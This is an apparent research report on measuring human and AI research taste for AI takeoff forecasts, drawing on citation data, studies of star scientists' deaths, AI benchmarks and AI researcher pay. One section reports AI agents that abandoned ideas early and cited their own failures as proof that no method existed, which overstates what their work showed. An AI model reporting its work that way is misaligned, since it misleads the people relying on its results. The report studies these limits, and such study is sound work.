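| Measure | Spread of the logarithm | Top 1 in 1,000 relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste in the AI Futures Model | 0.42 | 3.7 |
| Citations per paper, physicists' Q | 0.46 | 4.1 |
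| Expected citations over a career, physicists | 0.85 | 14 |
| Debugging time, 12 programmers | 1.0 | 24 |
| Papers in top journals, computer scientists | power law | 26 |
| Time on the bestseller list | 1.2 | 38 |
| Papers per author, Lotka's formula | power law | 600 |
| Value of start-up companies | 3.0 | 11,000 |

The figures vary mostly because the researchers counted different things. The figures are per paper, per career, per task or per company, and none is per unit of compute. Publication records don't include how many chips or how much laboratory equipment anyone used.

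Differences in compute could make the gap in taste look too large. AI 2027's estimate of how compute affects researchers' pace implies that someone with ten times the usual compute and ordinary taste would make 2.5 times the usual progress. If the most cited researchers also had ten times as much compute, a 4.1-fold gap in their results would reflect only a 1.6-fold gap in taste.

Because Q doesn't account for compute, it could also miss a large gap between researchers. Suppose two researchers write equally good papers, but one needs 5 experiments per paper and the other needs 50 of the same size. They have the same Q, although the first makes ten times as much progress with the same chips. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, so skill at avoiding them, which is a large part of research taste, is almost undetectable in citations.

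Citations are also only a rough measure of progress in AI. A popular dataset or survey article can collect thousands of citations without making any system cheaper to train, while a company may save a lot with a method it never publishes. The public training contest that Cunningham and Shetty describe is a better measure, because every record is a measured reduction in training time. But the list of records includes only the attempts that worked. To measure taste, a company would have to record who proposed each experiment, how much compute it used and how much it improved later systems, for every experiment, including the failures.

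## What happens when a leading scientist is lost

A publication record doesn't show what would have happened without the scientist. If a chemist with 100 papers had gone into banking instead, other chemists might have made many of the same discoveries a year or two later. They might also have made fewer discoveries themselves, because they never heard her ideas. Economists try to measure both effects by tracking what other scientists produce after a prominent scientist dies suddenly or loses a job for reasons unrelated to research. An ordinary resignation is harder to interpret, since people often leave when a project is going badly.

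The effect of losing a researcher can also test the aggregation rule, which combines individual researchers' taste into the laboratory's taste. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers whose taste varies as in the AI Futures Model, so that the best has 3.7 times the median taste. If the laboratory's taste is the average of everyone's, it falls by about 0.2% when the best researcher leaves. If that person chose every experiment and the second best takes over, it falls by about 12%, because the second best of 1,000 people is usually almost as good. The loss depends on how good the replacement is, so it can be small even when the gap between the best researcher and the median is large.

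### Co-authors after a star's death

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. Each had written papers with about 47 other medical-school faculty members. The economists matched almost all of these co-authors with scientists who were at the same career stage, had the same publication trend and had worked about as often with a star who was still alive. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the death, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

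The co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. As a check, the economists assigned made-up dates of death to the stars in the comparison group and found no effect.

The evidence favours the view that co-authors lost output because they lost the star's ideas, rather than the star's money and contacts. Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on a panel that awards government grants, and former students lost no more than other collaborators. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference either. But when the star was among the most cited quarter, co-authors lost about 11%, compared with 3% for the rest, while the star's research funding made little difference. Co-authors who worked on the topics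 most similar to the star's also lost more (12% according to the paper's text, though its published coefficients imply about 17%). Azoulay and colleagues call this case circumstantial. Some of the differences are only weakly significant, and they couldn't rule out that stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

A 5.3% loss across 47 co-authors equals the output of about 2.5 average co-authors. The true loss is lower, because this estimate counts a paper by several of the 47 more than once. A model that only adds up each researcher's own output would still miss part of a star's contribution.

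These losses are still small enough to be consistent with a rule close to averaging. Under the earlier formula, in which the best researcher directs a share s of the experiments, an 8.2% loss implies that s is about 4%, if researchers of average taste take over those experiments. Copying the best researcher would then multiply the laboratory's taste by 3.1, close to the 3.4 that averaging gives.

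But 4% is probably far too low an estimate for a single laboratory. Many of the co-authors ran laboratories of their own, and on average they had last published with the star nine years before the death. The study left out the students and staff in the star's own laboratory, over whom the star would have had much more influence.

### Losing an ordinary collaborator

Co-authors could also lose output when an unremarkable colleague dies. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studied 4,714 American patent inventors who died at 60 or younger. Most were not stars, and the average inventor had applied for 2.5 patents. The economists paired each with a living inventor who had the same birth year and number of patent applications, then used tax and patent records to compare the two groups' co-inventors.

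Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The fall in patents averaged about 9% over all the years after the death. The table includes comparable figures that Jaravel and colleagues cite from other studies.

| Collaborator lost | Fall in surviving collaborators' output |
|---|---|
| Star life scientist | 8% |
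| Star immunologist | 16% |
| Physicist of average quality | 13% |
| Chemist of average quality | 16.5% |
| Patent inventor | 9% on average, 15% after eight years |

The losses are no larger for stars than for ordinary collaborators, so an 8% fall after a star's death isn't by itself evidence that the star was exceptional. But the stars had much looser ties to their co-authors. They had co-written only about 3% of their co-authors' papers, while the inventors who died had been on more than half of the survivors' patents, on average. Excluding joint patents removes most of the surviving inventors' loss, whereas the stars' co-authors also published less without the star. Stars therefore seem to have much more influence than ordinary collaborators on work they take no part in.

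The inventors' earnings also suggest that ability matters. Survivors in the bottom quarter of earners lost about $2,700 a year when the dead collaborator was also in the bottom quarter, and about $6,600 a year when the collaborator was in the top quarter. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern holds for survivors at other earnings levels. The loss was also much larger when the dead inventor was among the most cited 2%. Survivors who had earned more than their dead collaborator had no clear loss.

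Jaravel and colleagues attribute most of the average effect to team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge useful only within one partnership. This capital seems to build up as partners work together, because the loss was larger after longer collaborations. Part of what looks like a researcher's taste may therefore belong to the partnership. An AI that copied only one partner's judgement might not reproduce that part, although a group of AI systems could build up team-specific capital of its own. A model that assigns a team's whole output to its best member would overestimate the gain from copying that person.

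Other inventors at the same company did slightly better after the death, perhaps because they got the dead inventor's job or resources. People who had worked with the co-inventors but never with the dead inventor showed no clear change. Most inventors thus seem replaceable to their companies, but not to their closest collaborators. Jaravel and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean coworkers are unimportant to each other. A company may badly need someone in a role and still lose little when a particular person leaves it.

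### Departments that lost their professors

Beginning in 1933, the Nazi government abruptly dismissed many scientists from German universities, and some departments lost far more than others. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. He followed them from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that the number or quality of their local colleagues affected their productivity. An early version of the paper did find a strong effect from losing good co-authors, so collaboration mattered more than being in the same department.

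The dismissals did reduce the output of departments as a whole. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger compared them with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

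These results fit together if a department's output is roughly the sum of what its members produce. Colleagues who stayed could publish as much as before, while the department lost the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written there. The lasting fall in output suggests that universities couldn't hire equally productive replacements, or enough of them. For an AI laboratory organised like these departments, averaging across researchers would be a better forecasting rule than assuming that the best one directs everything.

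Doctoral students depended much more on the people around them. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a mathematics faculty raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and added 6.3 lifetime citations. Good professors may have taught students how to choose problems, or helped them find jobs and publish. To the extent that they taught judgement, the average taste in a laboratory already includes some of what its best researchers know, and losing those researchers would lower that average only gradually.

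### Outsiders who move in

A leading scientist's death might slow the whole field, or it might let others try approaches that the scientist's presence had discouraged. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz was senior author of 12 papers in the five years before his death, and each defined a subfield. For one, on how yeast forms spores, the software found 72 related papers.

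The economists compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 in which a similar star was still alive. They left out the stars' own papers, so any decline would have to come from other people. The number of papers by former collaborators fell, but the number by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average, according to the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, that rise would offset a fall of about two thirds in the collaborators' output. Overall, the subfields grew relative to the comparison group.

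Many of the new papers were by scientists from other fields, drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to become highly cited. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found little sign that living stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep these scientists out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and they mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators still influenced funding or publication.

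When a star scientist dies, collaborators can lose a valuable source of ideas while newcomers bring other ideas to the field. The net effect on science is unclear, because the newcomers would presumably have written about something else otherwise. About half of the stars died after a long illness, which gave other scientists time to adjust beforehand.

This is a reason to doubt that every experiment a laboratory's best researcher chooses is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher chooses. Suppose the best researcher directs 50 of the laboratory's 100 experiments and hands 10 of those 50 to colleagues with average taste. Under the earlier formula, the laboratory's progress would fall by 11%. If the best researcher had already tried their most promising ideas, and colleagues had good ideas that nobody had tested, progress would fall by less and might even rise.

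The same problem could be worse if a company's AI researchers all copied one star's judgement. A scientist discouraged by a star can often find a grant elsewhere, but an idea that all the AI researchers reject may get no chips at all. However, the AIs would lack the reputation that keeps challengers away, unless the staff came to defer to them as well.

### From medical schools to AI companies

Life scientists mostly work in small groups, and both studies of star deaths warn against applying their results to fields that depend on expensive equipment. When a researcher leaves an AI company, the company keeps the chips and can give them to someone else the next day. If chips are the main constraint and a nearly equal colleague is available, the loss could be smaller than in the life sciences. Most chemistry and mathematics in the 1930s and 1940s needed far less equipment than training an AI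 system does, so the bombing of German universities may not show that people matter more than equipment in AI research.

Losing a star's ideas and teaching would hardly slow research in a takeoff as fast as the one in AI 2027, where the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year. Azoulay and colleagues needed three or four years of data to see a clear fall in co-authors' output, and students take even longer to become professors. However, losing the star's own choice of experiments could slow research immediately.

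Departures from AI companies would be more relevant than deaths, but harder to interpret. A researcher who joins a competitor takes ideas there, so total progress may not fall even if the first company's does. Researchers may also take teammates with them. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new employer after their company failed, and that those who moved together became more productive. Inventors who depended on a team generally produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. If an AI researcher left with five colleagues, an economist who overlooked the five would attribute the effect of losing all six people to one.

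A good study would therefore compare similar projects that did and didn't lose a leader, record who else left, and measure how much compute each project needed for later improvements. The effect might still be hard to detect. If the best researcher had directed everything and the second best took over, the 12% loss of taste would make a year of software progress take about thirteen and a half months, and a company that was adding chips and staff at the same time might never notice the delay.

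## Experiments that measure research taste

Publication records and departures can't separate a researcher's judgement from the chips, staff and money that came with the job. An experiment can do this by giving different researchers the same problem, computer and programmer. Several groups have built tests of research taste, but only one test holds all three constant. These groups wanted to measure AI, so most of the results concern how good AI taste is, and only a few concern how much people differ.

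### One chip, one coder, 40 hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. A Researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, gets one of eight research problems and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects instructions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. Another sends back any report in which the Coder offers advice.

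Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, within 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published another task that they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web pages in nine languages. The aim is for a small language model trained on the selection to predict new text as well as possible. A Researcher might start by giving every language an equal share, look at the model's score in each language, and then decide whether to filter out spam or repeat the scarce Zulu pages more often.

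The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field, and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and compare how much compute each run used to reach it. The run with the lower score counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. Because every run uses one chip, 2x means the same result in half the time on the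 same hardware. Takeoff models likewise treat taste as a multiplier on the pace of research.

The second measure is the final score, regardless of compute, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
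| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Four models have a higher multiplier than the best human attempt, but only Opus 5.5's interval excludes 1. Opus 5.5 also cost less, at $282 a run compared with $9,123 for an expert, including chips and wages.

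The 2.30 is an indirect comparison with people. Once a model passes the best expert's final score, the multiplier can't measure how far ahead it is, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5 and convert the result into human units. They do this separately for each task and assume that the conversion is the same at every score. Changing the comparison method has little effect on the trend, but any one model's level is less certain than the trend.

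The models beat the experts but worked differently. The best human runs averaged 49 proposed experiments, about twice as many as Opus 5.5. In the strongest of them, the expert began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result or cancelled one halfway. With more thinking, Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 1.29 at its highest, so a company could get more taste from the same model by spending more on running it.

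### A fast trend and a slow one

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. Before that it doubled every 14 months. The final score shows no such acceleration. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8.

Both trends come from the same runs, but they can differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, when most of the easy improvements are gone. A slightly better final score can therefore take many more hours of computing to reach. Opus 5.5 finishes only 14% higher than the best expert, but on average it matches the expert's result in the equivalent of about 17 hours.

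This could account for part of the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6 times. The later models may have improved much faster, or improvement may have stayed steady but begun to save more hours as models reached the flat part of the curve. The statistical test for a change in the trend can't distinguish between these explanations.

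Models are also improving slowly on a third measure. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

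The compute multiplier is the right unit for a takeoff forecast, because the forecast depends on how much faster research would go. But the 3.0-month doubling time is based on eight tasks and models spanning about nine months, and the other two measures don't confirm it.

### A measured rate in the AI Futures Model

When the AI Futures Project launched its model in December 2025, it said that only some of the parameters were based on data and the rest were intuitive guesses. The rate at which AI taste improves was among the most important guesses, and TasteVal offers a measurement to replace it. To use this measurement, Jaffe and Sherburn express the trend in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of months. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points, whereas Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points.

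| Result in the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves from 2030.5 to 2028.9. The change is this large because the model is close to the threshold at which progress keeps accelerating through taste alone. In Lifland's median case at launch, AI taste had to improve only about 27% faster to reach that threshold, and TasteVal's rate of improvement is 74% higher than Kokotajlo's.

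The 38% reported at launch came from Lifland's parameters in December 2025, and the 51% came from Kokotajlo's eight months later, before any substitution, so TasteVal doesn't explain the increase. Neither group has published how much of the difference comes from the forecaster and how much from the date, but the forecaster probably accounts for more of it. Kokotajlo already expected a faster takeoff than Lifland at launch, and the project's April 2026 update listed no change to a taste parameter, though Kokotajlo may have made one between April and August.

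Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, with good reason. The 95% interval around 4.6 points is 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. Before GPT-5.2, the rate was one doubling every 15.7 points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumes. Using that rate would have lowered the chance of a singularity. The substitution also assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments, and that results from one chip carry over to laboratories with many thousands of chips. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead supported the design of the test, so it suits their model well but isn't fully independent of it.

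Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate into the growth model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research taste for later work. If AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers, better taste makes progress in the model self-sustaining for most plausible values of the other parameters. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range for one key parameter, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

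### Agreement with experts and with citations

Other tests measure whether an AI can recognise good research before anyone does it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

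Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was close to the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies only about 25% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those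 18 pairs.

*TastyBench* measures research taste using citations instead of expert opinion. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over the following 15 months. Models compare the papers in pairs, seeing only a summary of each paper's core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

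The builders suspect that citations are a flawed measure, and the earlier evidence on copied references and luck supports this. If luck explains much of the difference between papers' citation counts, even a perfect judge of ideas couldn't predict the ranking well. Nobody has given the same task to human researchers, so the poor scores don't show that models have worse taste than people.

### Rejected by the original authors

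Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents much more freedom. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for chips, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the results.

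The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and settled for something duller. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then cited its own failures as evidence that no good method existed, although it still had 110 hours left.

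AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, except that it ran through its budget in about two days, leaving too little to test its best idea properly.

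Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the team are publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement. But the main faults were specific, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that didn't follow, and other researchers can check them against the material the team released.

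### Why the tests disagree

Claude Opus 4.8 took three of these tests. Its final scores in TasteVal matched the best human attempts, its score on TASTE was within the margin of error of chance, and in the third test both of its papers were clear rejections. So differences between models can't explain why the results differ.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 proposed about 23 experiments per run, and almost every attempted solution received a reliable score. Testing a bad guess took less than two hours of computing, and the model could see from the score that the guess was bad. In TASTE, a model judges each pair without ever learning how the research would turn out. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested got plenty of criticism and even ratings from AI reviewers, but no automatic score that measured whether they were closer to answering the question.

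Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by withholding the scores on four tasks and describing the goal only loosely. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks in this form, and their performance might have fallen as much. But one would expect a fall of about half if the models depend heavily on quick, clean feedback.

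In TasteVal, the task also specifies what counts as success, and the Researcher can't stop until the budget runs out. The paper-writing agents had to judge for themselves whether they had succeeded and when to stop, and they did both badly. An agent that gives up after 14 hours when it is allowed to stop might do well in a test that forces it to keep going.

A second cause is that TasteVal scores the results of experiments the Coder ran, while TASTE scores agreement with the opinions of ten researchers. A model with better judgement than those researchers would lose marks on TASTE whenever it was right and they were wrong. The field may also matter, because a new training method can be judged by whether it lowers the error, while the value of a safety project can depend on what future AI systems are like.

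Together, the tests suggest that the best models now match or exceed experts at what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, at least on small problems with quick and reliable scores. The models are much weaker at strategic taste, which includes choosing a direction and recognising that it has failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. If most of it depends on improving a known score, TasteVal is the better guide to takeoff. If a few strategic choices account for most progress, TasteVal's 3.0-month doubling time could hold for a year while research speeds up much less than the substitution implies.

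*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) finds that strong models can produce many reasonable ideas, but that their range is narrower than human research taste and systematically different from it. This gives some support to AI 2027's discount for lost diversity, but doesn't show whether the discount should be one half.

### What the tests show about people

TasteVal comes closest to measuring the gap between human experts, because several of them attempted the same task with the same chip and the same Coder. But Jaffe and Sherburn publish full results only for the best attempt on each task. They mention a "large variance in human performance" and include a chart that pools all the tasks and shows the middle 40% of human runs. They give no scores for individual experts, so nobody else can calculate how far apart two people were on the same problem.

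The missing spread also affects how Opus 5.5, with 2.3 times the baseline's taste, ranks among people. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline is on average the best of three people. If taste has the AI Futures Model's spread of 0.42, the best of three typically has 1.4 times the median expert's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have 3.3 times the median, which is roughly the top 1 in 400 people. If the spread is 1.0, the best of three typically has 2.3 times the median and Opus 5.5 has 5.4 times, but that is only about the top 1 in 20. The more people differ in taste, the further a model with this result is from the best human.

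The published interval of 1.15 to 4.37 accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation in the models' runs, but not for uncertainty in the human baseline. Recruiting a different 24 experts would typically move the baseline by about 12% if the spread is 0.42, and by about 30% if it is 1.0.

In TASTE, two researchers who judged the same pair of proposals agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. If their judgements follow a bell curve with a correlation of ρ, they agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgements raised agreement to 68%, or a correlation of about 0.5.

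Low agreement is hard to interpret. Agreement would be close to chance if none of the ten could tell which proposals were better, which would mean they hardly differed in taste. It would also be close to chance if only two or three of them could tell, which would mean they differed a great deal. Only the results of carrying out the proposals could show which explanation is right. The proposals may also have been too similar to separate, because one model wrote them all and Baig and colleagues had already discarded the weaker ones.

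The discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Only the different expectations about facts are clearly differences in taste in the sense used in takeoff models. Careful reading would prevent the misreadings, whether the reader is a person or an AI.

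None of these tests can show whether the best researchers find things that others never would. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort solutions by originality. Among the experts' final solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Neither the experts nor the AI models invented anything new, but forty hours on one chip may be too little for a large idea. Kirgis and colleagues had only one human paper on each question, so they couldn't compare a strong human team with an average one.

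The 24 expert runs already provide much of the data for a first measurement of the human gap. If comparing experts on the same task gave a spread of exactly 0.42, the 95% interval with 24 people on eight tasks would be about 0.31 to 0.64, and the top researcher in 1,000 would have between 2.6 and 7.2 times the median taste. Some of the spread would be luck, because each expert made only one attempt, and the models' six runs per task could be used to estimate roughly how much. The experts would also be more alike than researchers in general, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose people with experience in each problem. Thirty experts on each task would narrow the range to about 3.3 to 4.2 times the median, and at $9,123 a run, all 240 runs would cost about $2.2 million.

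## What AI researchers were paid in 2025 and 2026

Pay is another possible measure of how much researchers differ, because a company making an offer has to decide what the researcher is worth to it. In the summer of 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was offering some AI researchers more than $100 million while staffing a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had hired Alexandr Wang in June to lead the group as part of a $14.3 billion investment in his data company, Scale AI. The reported offers are hard to compare because some are signing bonuses, some are yearly pay and others are totals over several years.

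### The $100 million claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known figure on his brother's podcast (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*, 2025). He said Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

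Nine days later, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a staff meeting that Altman was "being dishonest", in leaked remarks described in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025). Bosworth objected to the idea that Meta was making such offers to "every single person". But he also told employees that Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that the people in those roles "do command a premium", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

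Three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta were reported to have received $100 million signing bonuses. One of them, Lucas Beyer, called the report "fake news". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said many of the published numbers were inaccurate. In the same interview, he acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*).

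These denials don't rule out a few packages worth $100 million or more. Bosworth denied that the offers went to everyone, which Altman hadn't quite claimed, and Beyer spoke only for himself and two colleagues. Both Altman and Bosworth also had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted to keep his staff, and Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who might have wondered why they earned so much less than new hires. Most plausibly, Meta made a few very large offers, and Altman either exaggerated how common they were or described a large first year of pay as a signing bonus.

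### The individual packages

Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left his university course, reportedly turned down $125 million from Meta. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a *New York Times* report, Zuckerberg then met him in person and raised the offer to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year.

Ruoming Pang had led the team that built Apple's AI models. Bloomberg reported that Meta hired him in July 2025 for more than $200 million over several years. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* adds that the money depended on meeting milestones.

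The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Boss Hunting, reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the figure assumed top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance". Tulloch declined the offer. Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, dismissed this account as "inaccurate and ridiculous", adding that all such packages depended on a rise in the share price.

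Two unnamed sources told Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, that Meta had made offers at the other end of the range, from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year.

| Package | Average per year | Source of the figure | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's offers to OpenAI staff, according to Altman | Over $100 million, plus a $100 million bonus | A named competitor; Meta disputed it | None stated |
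| Meta's largest offers, up to $300 million over four years | Up to $75 million | Wired | Could exceed $100 million in the first year |
| Deitke, $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | *New York Times* | Stock and cash |
| Pang, over $200 million over several years | $33–50 million if it ran for four to six years | Bloomberg | Milestones |
| Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over six years or more | Up to $250 million | *Wall Street Journal*, from unnamed sources; Meta denied it | Top bonuses and a soaring share price |
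| Smaller Meta offers | $2–20 million | Two unnamed sources | None stated |

None of these amounts comes from Meta, which declined to comment to Axios on its recruits' pay, apart from Stone's statement about Tulloch (*These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*, 2025). The figures for Deitke and Pang are the most useful, because each concerns one person who took the job. Tulloch's is the least useful, because it is the most he could have earned from an offer that he refused and Meta disputes. Its average of $250 million a year shouldn't go into any estimate of what researchers earned.

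### Cash, shares and conditions

Nobody has published how any of these packages were split between cash and stock. Axios reported that they often leaned heavily towards stock options, so a fall in Meta's share price could wipe out much of their value. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it pays nothing if the market price stays below that. A grant of shares is safer because its value falls only in proportion to the share price. If four fifths of a $250 million package were share grants and the share price halved before the employee received any, the package would be worth $150 million. If the same four fifths were options to buy at the original price, only the $50 million in cash would be left.

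*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, instead describes large cash bonuses and pay that was sometimes far easier to turn into cash than the options other companies offer. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Meta's shares are publicly traded and employees can sell them as soon as they vest (become theirs to keep), while staff at a private company such as OpenAI have to wait for a chance to sell.

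According to the DeepLearning.AI article, some of Meta's offers also included compensation for shares that recruits would lose by leaving their old employer. For example, someone who gives up $50 million in unvested shares to accept a $200 million package is $150 million better off. The reported totals don't separate this replacement money from new pay, so they probably overstate how much Meta raised recruits' earnings.

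### What OpenAI paid to keep its staff

After several researchers left for Meta, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, promised the rest in a memo that the company was "recalibrating comp" (Kopytoff 2025, *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*). According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI then handed out retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, let new employees' options vest sooner, and offered more stock than its competitors. The article doesn't give an average for the stock.

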